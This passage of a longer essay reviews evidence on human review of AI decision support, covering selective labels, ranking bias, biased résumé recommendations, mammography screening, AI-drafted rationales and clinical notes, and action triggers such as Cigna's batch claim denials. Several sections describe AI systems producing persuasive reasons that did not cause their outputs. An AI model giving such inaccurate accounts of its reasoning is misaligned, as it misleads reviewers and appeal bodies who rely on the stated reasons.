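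The system's two kinds of error therefore leave different evidence. When it forwards an unsuitable applicant, the recruiter may notice or the new employee may do badly, but when it rejects a suitable one, nothing further happens to reveal the mistake. The employer's record shows that 60 of the 80 people forwarded were suitable, and it would show the same if 300 applicants had been suitable and the system had missed 240 of them. An outsider could not tell the difference either, unless a lawsuit opened the files.

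Retraining the system on its own results can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small worked case in which each applicant has a single feature x, equal to 1 or −1. A model with one parameter θ estimates the chance of success as

σ(θx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)),

and the organisation accepts an applicant when θx is at least zero. Any positive θ lets in everyone with x = 1 and rejects everyone with x = −1. In the example, all the accepted applicants succeed, so the new training data contain only successes with x = 1. The training loss on such data is −log σ(θ), which keeps falling as θ grows, so retraining pushes θ to the highest value allowed. If that limit is 5, the model ends up giving applicants with x = −1 a 0.7% chance of success. It has not seen a single outcome for such an applicant since it went into use, and more data of the same kind would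 not change the estimate.

The gap also makes it hard to compare a new system with an old one. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision process that the organisation wants to improve. If the new system would accept someone whom the old one rejected, there is no outcome to show which was right.

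Models can be trained on human decisions instead of the missing outcomes, because a decision exists for every case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated this for child-maltreatment hotlines, where agencies see outcomes only for the calls they investigate. Hiding the outcomes of the uninvestigated calls did not change the model of human decisions, but it reduced the performance of all the other methods. However, a model of human decisions learns which calls staff would have picked, so it can also learn to miss the cases they overlook.

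Disagreement between people can reveal some of what is missing. Suppose a bank assigns loan files at random to two officers. One approves 60% of files, and 3% of those borrowers default. The other approves 80%, and 5% default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict officer would, the default rate on the extra files is

(0.80 × 5% − 0.60 × 3%) / 0.20 = 11%.

The bank now knows that 89% of the extra borrowers, whom the strict officer would have refused, repaid. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea formally, though it calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong. Even an approximate comparison works only while officers differ. A bank that replaces both officers with one model and one cut-off loses the comparison. It then has to obtain the missing outcomes deliberately, for example by lending to a sample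 of the applicants it would otherwise reject.

### Position in the list

Order affects who gets picked even when every case stays visible. Fabris and colleagues asked 142 online participants to shortlist candidates for ten jobs. Each participant saw lists of 10 or 20 candidates and had to pick one or three. In every condition, well under half of the picks came from the bottom half of the list. Half would have come from there if position and merit made no difference.

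| What varied | Share of picks from the bottom half |
|---|---|
| Candidates' fitness for the job | 18% when it varied widely, 31% when it was similar |
| Candidates' details | 22% behind a click, 27% in full view |
| Length of the list | 23% with 20 candidates, 26% with 10 |
| Number to pick | 23% with one, 26% with three |
| Mention of AI selection | 24% with it, 25% without it |

On this measure, only the gaps for fitness and for hidden details were clearly larger than chance would explain. The effect of a single click is useful to know because an employer can remove the click. Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates made no detectable difference, so they were probably responding to the order itself.

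These shares overstate the effect of position, because better candidates tended to rank higher and a careful reader would have picked them more often anyway. Comparing two orderings of the same candidates isolates that effect better. When the ranking moved candidates with non-European names down the list, they were 22% less likely to be shortlisted than candidates with European names. When it moved them up, the gap fell to 1%. In the half of the experiment where participants relied most on rank, the same change reduced the gap from 41% to 2%.

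Listing non-European candidates first only made them as likely to be shortlisted as European candidates, so order wasn't the only factor. Non-European candidates whose employers and universities were also foreign, and who used less common terms for their experience, made the shortlist 12% of the time, compared with 18% for those with only a foreign name. The participants were crowdworkers, and professional recruiters may read further down a list.

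People also favour the top of a list when the order is random. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) randomised the order to check for position bias and found more of it in humans than in AI agents. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), language models also increasingly favoured earlier options as the list grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Renumbering the options in reverse didn't remove this bias.

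An applicant may therefore be disadvantaged twice, because the model may favour files it receives early, such as those first in alphabetical order, and the recruiter then favours whoever the model put first. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a feedback loop in which a system that learns from users' clicks keeps promoting whatever it has already shown at the top. Running the model several times on the same candidates in different random orders can partly correct its own bias, but a recruiter who reads the list once has no comparable way to correct for order.

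### The résumé-screening experiment

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people correct a biased recommendation when they can still see the other candidates. Their 528 online participants completed 1,526 usable scenarios across 16 occupations. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic (depending on the group), and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so that the researchers could discard scenarios where the participant wasn't paying attention.

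The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them control the bias. Some recommendations were neutral. Moderately biased ones favoured one group about as often as real language models had in a separate test, and severely biased ones included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. There were three places and four qualified candidates, so every valid choice favoured one group two to one. The researchers measured which group it was.

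Without any recommendation, participants favoured White candidates 49% of the time for high-status jobs and 41% for low-status jobs. The difference between these rates and those with neutral recommendations could easily be chance. Under severe bias, participants favoured White candidates for high-status jobs 90% of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates, and 9% when it recommended only the others. The figures for low-status jobs were 85% and 14%. Reversing the recommendation therefore moved the outcome by 81 percentage points for high-status jobs and 71 for low-status ones, close to the 72 points in the Anthropic trial.

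When the system was moderately biased, participants showed almost the same degree of bias. For high-status jobs, recommendations that favoured White candidates about 74% of the time led participants to favour them 75% of the time.

Since the four candidates were equally qualified, participants could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker without choosing a weaker candidate. The 90% figure doesn't show that they would have followed the AI if it had recommended someone obviously worse. But close calls between qualified people are common in hiring, and they are where discrimination is hardest to detect. An employer that relies on human review to catch a biased system needs that review to work in these cases.

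Participants' low opinions of the AI gave them limited protection from its influence. Those who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-White ones. Previous hiring experience didn't noticeably reduce the AI's influence, though the analysis of participants' traits was exploratory.

In its account of the study, the University of Washington (2025) suggests that employers could reduce the bias by adding implicit association tests, which measure unconscious associations, to hiring training. Participants who took such a test first chose candidates who went against the usual stereotypes up to 13% more often. But none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was statistically significant, so employers can't rely on this effect. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, says in the same account that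 users shouldn't carry all the responsibility for biased systems.

All five résumés were on the screen. In a real hiring process with a cut-off, the candidates the system disfavoured might never have appeared, in which case even a fully independent reviewer could not have chosen them.

### The MASAI mammography trial

AI scores can also help an organisation use its reviewers' attention better, and the strongest evidence comes from breast cancer screening. (In medicine, "screening" means testing people without symptoms.) In Sweden's national programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial used AI to decide which scans needed two readers.

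The AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, while detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. If every scan in the comparison group had two readings, a 44% cut leaves an average of 1.12 readings per scan, so most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

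The main worry was that a single reader would miss more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Among 105,934 randomised women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial required that AI support not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that requirement.

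Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The higher sensitivity comes mostly from extra detections. Screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, which had about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93, calculated from the rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). Later screening would presumably have found many of the extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. The European panel considers real benefit more likely, because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

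MASAI could measure its misses because a missed cancer usually comes to light. A woman with a growing tumour eventually sees a doctor whatever score the AI gave her scan, and the researchers can link the diagnosis to that score. The clinic also keeps the image, so researchers can re-examine it. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier scans of 429 women with interval cancers and had two radiologists judge whether the cancer had been visible. Employers get no comparable follow-up on the job applicants they reject.

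A person also read every woman's scans in the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, which scored past scans from the Norwegian programme, suggests that this safeguard matters a good deal. The version of the software that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. A programme that sent only top-scoring scans to a radiologist would have missed the other 12.9%, or 6.5% with a newer version. Both versions gave the top score to fewer than half of the interval cancers, so a lower score did not rule out cancer.

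The results may not transfer directly to countries with different programmes or staffing. The UK is preparing its own trial, EDITH. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that AI won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### AI-conducted job interviews

AI can also bring measurable gains in hiring, if the employer sets up the comparison in advance. Jabarian and Henkel worked with a firm that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines. From March to June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI asked the questions and adapted its follow-ups. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and the applicant's standardised test scores, then decided whether to make an offer.

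Applicants assigned to the AI received offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a human, a relative increase of 12%. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Most of the firm's recruiters had predicted the AI would do no better than they did. The interview transcripts suggest the AI did better because it covered more of the required topics and drew out more of what recruiters look for.

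Job starts rose by more than offers did, with about 5% more starts per offer (1.18 / 1.12), so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to weaker applicants. The higher offer rate alone would be little evidence of this, because the recruiters might simply have become more lenient. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revised version of the paper, add that the productivity of the people hired didn't decline.

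The researchers counted outcomes for everyone they had assigned, including the 5% who ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine and the 7% whose calls had technical problems. Leaving those people out would have made the AI's results look better than they were. Counting everyone also avoids part of the selective labels problem, which is that nobody can know how a rejected applicant would have performed. Every applicant either was or wasn't working at the firm a month after starting, so the researchers could compare all the applicants in both groups.

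eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* also reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human-led ones. The study covers one firm and one kind of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended. The firm makes offers to anyone who meets its quality standard. An employer with only 10 vacancies couldn't make 12% more offers, though it might choose better people.

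The experiment shows that the AI interviews led to more lasting hires from the same pool. But about 90% of applicants in both groups received no offer, and the experiment can't show how many of them would have done well. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* that the firm now uses this kind of random assignment when it deploys its own AI.

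## How AI-written reasons shape and justify a decision

A case that gets past the cut-off often reaches the reviewer with a *rationale*, the written reasons attached to a recommendation or a decision. A credit officer might read that "steady income and low existing debt support a limit of £40,000", agree, and leave the sentence in the file as the bank's reasons. The sentence may have persuaded the officer, and it replaces the reasons the officer would have written. It may also be wrong about why the system recommended £40,000, because a system can produce a sensible reason that played no part in its calculation.

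### Reasons read before the decision

Explanations are supposed to help people tell good advice from bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested this with online workers who classified beer and book reviews as positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. About 100 people per condition saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Some groups also saw an explanation, which for the reviews highlighted phrases that supported the answer.

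On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence score and 88% when they also saw an explanation. But on beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, though, explanations improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews without help, so they may have learned to trust it less.

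Language models can write a full argument for a prediction instead of highlighting phrases, but this doesn't necessarily make people's decisions more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw its reasons, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral reasons made people follow the predictions more often but didn't measurably improve their accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones, even though participants learned after every answer whether it was correct. The extremely persuasive reasons seemed to work less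 well than the neutral ones, perhaps because readers found them overdone.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that adding reasons to AI advice slightly improved people's accuracy. The 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a model that was right 75% of the time. The reasons led them to follow correct advice more often but did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. People who follow a fairly accurate system more often will make more correct decisions, even if they learn nothing about when to doubt it.

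This kind of gain depends on the system staying accurate. In a two-way choice, suppose a display raises the rate at which people follow correct advice by r and wrong advice by w. If the AI is right a fraction a of the time, overall accuracy changes by

ar − (1 − a)w.

Mishra and colleagues also tested a display that showed separate verdicts from the car's photographs and its specifications. It raised the two rates by 4.9 and 6.1 percentage points. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, those shifts would improve decision accuracy by about 2 points, which is too small a gain for the experiment to distinguish from chance. With an AI that is right half the time, the same shifts would lower accuracy by about 0.6 points. The display had its effect when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

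### When reasons help people find errors

Cohen, Feng and colleagues got a much better result with LSAT questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). They compared groups of 20 people. One group saw only ChatGPT-5's answers, and another also saw its reasons.

| Task and support | Followed correct advice | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
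| Used cars, no reasons | 69.9% | 40.0% | 62.4% |
| Used cars, AI-written reasons | 74.6% | 37.7% | 65.4% |
| LSAT, no reasons | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, AI-written reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The LSAT group given reasons was more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. The car buyers scored well below the AI's 75% and would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Even the LSAT group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

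An LSAT question contains everything readers need to check the argument, so they can find a bad step in the reasoning. That probably explains much of the difference. When Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles instead, AI-written reasons didn't improve accuracy over the AI's answer alone. In another of their experiments, 27 people solved such puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Average confidence hardly changed after the answer, but the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 without improving accuracy.

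Evidence that the reader can check may be more useful than a longer argument. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on language models, while sources helped people reject wrong answers. Explanations and sources could also both make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. Arguments for the other side may help too. In an exploratory analysis in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw AI-written arguments for both possible answers were more accurate on questions where the AI's guess was wrong.

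### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasoning

Many decisions depend on values, so a reviewer may accept a recommendation but dislike the reasons for it, or the reverse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguished agreement with a recommendation from agreement with its reasons. (This Park is not the author of *Behavioural feasible set*.) The study's 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers.

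One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because attending shows care, and another recommended it because attending would strengthen the person's reputation. The third adviser recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

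| Adviser's recommendation | Adviser's reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Option the participant's values favoured | Participant's stronger value | 31% |
| Option the participant's values favoured | Competing value | 29% |
| Opposite option | Participant's stronger value | 40% |

When the recommendation matched the participant's values, the choice of reasons made no detectable difference. People preferred an adviser that disagreed with them but appealed to values they held, perhaps because they wanted a second opinion. No adviser used the competing value to argue for the opposite option, so the experiment can't show how much of the 40% was due to the shared reasons.

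The preference disappeared when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks. They refused all three advisers 12% of the time for consultation, 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting on their behalf. The experiment measured choices between advisers and didn't test whether people followed the advice, but the results suggest that liking an adviser's reasoning is a poor guide to how much authority people would give it.

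### Drafts that become the record

A reviewer who has made a decision still has to write down the reasons, and an AI draft saves some of that work. If the reviewer formed a view first and edits the draft to match, the draft does little harm. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that the draft can also change the reviewer's view. In the study, six radiation oncologists answered simulated messages from cancer patients, first on their own and later by editing drafts from GPT-4.

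The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice, and fewer instructions to come in for an examination. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. The doctors also rated the safety of the 100 drafts, with two doctors rating some of them. In 11 of the 156 ratings, the doctor reported a risk of severe harm, and in one, a risk of death.

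Doctors discard many AI-drafted replies to patients in practice. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examined 919 replies at a Dutch hospital. Doctors started from the draft in 58% of cases but kept a substantial part of it in only 227 replies, about a quarter. Those 227 replies contained a median of 86% of the draft's words. Drafts saved no measurable time overall. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that doctors in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all those they used.

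Word counts can miss the most important edits. In an example from the Dutch hospital, the draft advised waiting three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending in a stool sample, while the doctor advised four. Changing that one word would have altered the medical advice but barely changed the overlap score.

Doctors keep more of the draft in clinical notes, which AI "scribes" write from recordings of the consultation. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians at the University of California, Davis changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of notes untouched. Physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so a hospital-wide figure is a poor guide to any one doctor's checking. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words per note, and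 in at least half of the notes they deleted nothing.

Light editing is reasonable when a draft is good, and most of the Davis notes were. But physicians who rated 356 drafts found that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm. Omissions, which are hard to spot in any summary, were the most common fault, at 18%. Human review can still remove many mistakes. *For the record*, a review of these tools, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition.

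Planting errors in drafts tests more directly how closely people read them. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

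Clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes mostly correct facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 passages that clinicians had changed in 200 notes. Tests, procedures and related orders were involved in 40% of the changes and symptoms in 30%. Only 4.1% altered how certain the note sounded, for example by changing "due to" to "likely due to". The drafts may already have expressed the right amount of doubt. If they were too confident, though, clinicians rarely corrected this, and the next doctor would read a guess as a settled diagnosis.

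People also seem to edit more carefully when they expect someone to challenge the record. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians who did more complex diagnostic work and faced more billing and legal scrutiny reported putting more effort into corrections. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) found in *Editing with AI* that eye doctors who told the AI what to change, instead of changing the text themselves, saved effort but introduced errors.

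### Police reports

Prosecutors and courts use police reports to reconstruct events they didn't witness, so an error in a draft can affect a charge or a trial. Draft One, made by the police-technology company Axon, writes reports from officers' body-camera audio. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes such tools, describes a study in which 92 senior officers rated 80 reports, including 20 drafted with Draft One. The officers couldn't tell which reports were AI-assisted, but they rated those reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. They judged accuracy from the text, so their ratings don't establish that the AI-assisted reports contained more errors.

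*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), written by the developers of a different tool, reports better results. Experts who didn't know which reports were AI-assisted compared 113 pairs and gave the assisted ones higher scores for terminology. Most of the other differences were small enough to be due to chance. Better terminology is an improvement, but it can also make a weak account look more reliable.

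### Whether the reasons describe the cause

A reader may take a clear explanation as evidence of how the system reached its answer. The LSAT part of Bansal and colleagues' experiment shows why that inference is weak. They had no automated method that could write reasonable explanations for these questions, so they condensed a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote a supporting argument by hand for each wrong option. Participants saw the explanation for whichever answer the model picked.

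These arguments played no part in the model's choice, but they still made participants more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. An explanation can therefore persuade people without accurately describing why the model made its choice.

The same doubt applies to explanations that language models write themselves. Marusich and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to state its prediction first and then explain it. Because the model generates text in order, the explanation couldn't have influenced the prediction. It might still describe the calculation correctly, but the text alone can't establish that. The prediction stayed the same in 111 of 116 cases whether the prompt asked for neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive reasons, so a more forceful explanation didn't mean that there were stronger grounds for the prediction.

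Asking for the reasons before the answer would remove the timing problem, but the reasons could still omit something that affected the answer. Changing the fact cited in the explanation is a more informative test. If the explanation for a predicted pass is that the student has few absences, an auditor can raise the absences from 2 to 20 and run the case again. If the prediction stays the same across many such cases, absences probably weren't the main cause.

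### What an appeal body can learn from the file

Suppose a benefits caseworker signs an AI-drafted refusal that says the claimant missed two appointments, but the system recommended refusal because the claimant had changed address frequently. On appeal, the panel confirms that the claimant missed the appointments and upholds the refusal. It never considers whether the changes of address were a fair ground, because the file doesn't mention them. The panel may also believe that the caseworker weighed the missed appointments, when the caseworker only found the draft convincing.

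Auditors face a similar problem, because AI can supply full, specific reasons for every file, whether or not the caseworker read the evidence. Rushed caseworkers used to leave thin or generic reasons, which helped auditors choose which files to examine. The senior officers failed to identify AI-assisted police reports, which suggests that auditors can't rely on writing style either.

People can also be wrong about why they made a decision, and most analysts in the Anthropic trial repeated their agent's arguments when explaining their choices. But a panel can at least ask a caseworker which documents they opened and what they thought before reading the draft. Even this questioning is harder if the organisation discards the draft. The digital-rights group EFF reported in July 2025 that Axon's Draft One didn't keep its original drafts. An Axon product manager said this was deliberate, to spare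 customers "disclosure headaches". If a police report written with Draft One says that a suspect made a threatening gesture, a court may be unable to tell whether the officer saw it or the software inferred it from the audio. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept AI-assisted police narratives.

Supporters of drafted reasons can argue that they make decisions more consistent. Chen and colleagues' results support this. Agreement between doctors on the content of replies rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Treating similar cases equally is a benefit, particularly where reviewers previously differed for no good reason.

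Agreement can rise without any improvement in accuracy, for example when several approvers consult the same model. If two caseworkers independently make the right yes-or-no decision 70% of the time, they agree in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). If both sign drafts from a system that is right 70% of the time, they always agree but are still wrong in 30% of cases. The extra consistency is worth having if someone has tested the drafts against good evidence about the right outcome.

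Drafted reasons may also make decisions easier to contest, and the argument for this seems stronger. A specific reason, such as "you missed appointments on 3 and 17 May", gives a claimant something to disprove, which "you do not meet the criteria" doesn't. This can work even if the stated reason wasn't the system's real one, provided the office must reopen the case when the claimant disproves it.

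That protection fails if the office can generate another reason. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues had a language model argue both sides of each dilemma, using either of two competing values to support each side, so a plausible replacement is easy to produce. None of these studies followed a decision through an appeal, and the effect on real outcomes is unknown. But a claimant can challenge a refusal much more easily if it cites records they can obtain and the office has kept both the original draft and the caseworker's changes.

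## How a recommendation becomes an action

A draft refusal has no effect on a claimant until a person or software sends it. An *action trigger* is the rule, default or permission that turns an AI output into an action by the organisation. It might be a "send" button, a field the system has already filled in, or a rule that pays every invoice up to £500. Organisations often change these triggers to save time, and people may not notice that the change also gives the system more authority.

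Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, gives the example of a billing department where an AI system looks up customers' accounts and drafts replies for employees to send. The company could later add one-click sending, then let the system edit case records, and then let it close a narrow class of "routine" cases. The system's replies might stay the same throughout. Holmström argues that each increase in autonomy needs its own authorisation and evidence, because otherwise a company can keep extending a system's authority while believing it is only improving efficiency.

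### From suggestion to automatic action

Suppose the billing system recommends refusing a customer's refund request. The company could connect that recommendation to the actual refusal in at least six ways.

| Arrangement | What the employee does to send the refusal | What the employee does to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Writes and sends it | Nothing |
| Pre-filled default | Submits the form as it stands | Notices the entry and changes it |
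| One-click approval | Clicks "approve" | Clicks "reject" and usually works out another reply |
| Batch approval | Clicks once for the whole batch | Opens the batch, finds the case and removes it |
| Action unless someone objects | Nothing | Objects before the deadline |
| Automatic action with exceptions | Nothing | Sets an exception beforehand or reverses the refusal afterwards |

If the employee is ill for a week, refusals that need the employee's approval will wait, but refusals that go out unless someone objects will still be sent on schedule. The objection rule also makes the company's records less informative, because they look the same whether the employee read the case and agreed or never opened it.

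Suppose the system recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and the employee has time to read 300 chosen at random. The employee catches about 30 of the mistakes. If refusals need approval, the other 700 cases stay in a queue. If refusals go out unless someone objects, all 700 customers receive one, including about 70 who should have had a refund. However, the queue also delays a correct answer for about 630 customers. A company could reasonably prefer the objection rule where delay is harmful and mistakes are easy to reverse.

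Batch approval still requires a person's click, but that click provides very little information about any one case. Even if only 2% of recommendations are wrong, an employee who approves a whole batch of 50 has a 64% chance of approving at least one mistake (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

When the system acts automatically, the employee sees only the kinds of case that someone anticipated. Holmström's examples of exceptions in billing include contradictory records, signs of fraud and customers who say they are in financial hardship. In many such designs, the system also has to recognise the exception. If a customer writes "I've just lost my job" and the system doesn't classify this as hardship, the case goes through as routine and the employee doesn't get a chance to correct the mistake.

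### Unequal effort

Even if the trigger stays the same, an organisation can give a system more authority by making its recommendations harder to reject than to accept. Suppose a caseworker needs two minutes to check and accept a recommendation but twelve to check and reject one, because a rejection requires a written explanation. The caseworker has a target of 180 cases in a seven-hour day. Checking all 180 takes six hours, which leaves time for six explanations. If 18 of the recommendations are wrong, the caseworker must let 12 of them stand or miss the target. Without the explanations, the caseworker could reject all 18 and finish an hour early.

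The caseworker has the same formal authority in both versions. Holmström makes a similar point about throughput targets, which reward fast acceptance until checking a recommendation becomes slower and more socially awkward than accepting it.

Even without a target, it matters if rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. If a caseworker would spend up to 50 minutes preventing a mistake they were sure would happen, a rejection that takes ten extra minutes is worthwhile only when the recommendation is more than 20% likely to be wrong (10/50). If rejection took just one extra minute, the threshold would fall to 2%. Many recommendations that the caseworker considers doubtful would fall between those two thresholds, so the design of the form would determine whether they were accepted or rejected.

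A UK Home Office tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) reportedly has this kind of imbalance. Eastern Eye (2024) reports that IPIC has been in operation since 2019–2020 and suggests actions, including enforcement, in the cases of adult and child migrants. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that IPIC's "business rules" include or exclude certain conditions to recommend the next action for staff to consider. Each rule starts from the widest possible pool of records, and the aim is to save staff from searching for the next suitable case. IPIC therefore influences which cases officials look at as well as what they do about them.

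*Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that the group spent a year making freedom-of-information requests before it received documents about the tool. PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms* reports that the training materials require caseworkers to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Eastern Eye reports that the government has responded to critics by saying a human official reviews every recommendation.

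Both accounts can be true. An official can review every case and still find it quicker to accept the recommendation, so the government's answer doesn't address the imbalance. How much the imbalance matters depends on details such as the length of the explanation required for a rejection. Picking a reason from a menu takes seconds, but writing a paragraph that a manager will read may take long enough to discourage officials from rejecting.

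The Home Office would also have good reason to ask for explanations, since they can show which business rules produce bad recommendations. But if officials explain only the recommendations they reject, the files contain no comparable evidence that anyone thought about the ones they accepted. Requiring a reason for both would make accepting and rejecting take similar effort, though officials might soon paste in a stock sentence for each.

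Privacy International complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025. Computer Weekly reports that the 94-page complaint covers IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. According to PPC Land, the second tool processed 1,768 quarterly reviews of electronic monitoring between May and August 2023.

### Cigna's batch denials

The best-known case of batch approval predates the current generation of AI systems. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the US health insurer Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. The system, PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), checked each claim against a list matching treatments to diagnoses. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied roughly 60,000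 in one month.

At that average, doctors spent about 100 hours on the 300,000 denials, and the medical director spent about 20 hours on 60,000. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 files would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from Becker's Payer Issues, reports that a former Cigna doctor described the actual procedure as "click and submit" and said that 50 claims took ten seconds.

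The doctors had the formal authority to deny a claim, but nobody can assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the list had nearly all the real authority. The doctors' signatures were therefore almost no evidence of whether a denial was correct. The speed of the reviews doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because a mismatch between treatment and diagnosis can be a good reason to refuse payment.

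Cigna defended PxDx partly by saying that it also approves claims. Maya Miller, one of the ProPublica reporters, told PBS that this was true of claims that matched the list, but that the investigation concerned the large batch that didn't. Cigna also said that a denial should not create extra out-of-pocket costs for patients who used in-network providers, but ProPublica reported that the system left people with unexpected bills.

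Once a doctor had submitted a batch, a patient who wanted to reverse a denial had to appeal. Becker's Payer Issues notes that the process may save Cigna millions of dollars a year when members don't appeal. An employee's failure to object and a customer's failure to appeal both leave the original output in place, though the customer usually knows less than the employee about how the company reached it.

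Cigna members filed a class action in federal court in Sacramento in July 2023. They accuse Cigna of rejecting claims without the individual examination that California law requires, according to an Associated Press report carried by News 12 New York (2023). According to The Hospitalist, the plaintiffs argue that state rules entitle them to a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, while Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding.

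### Permission requests from AI agents

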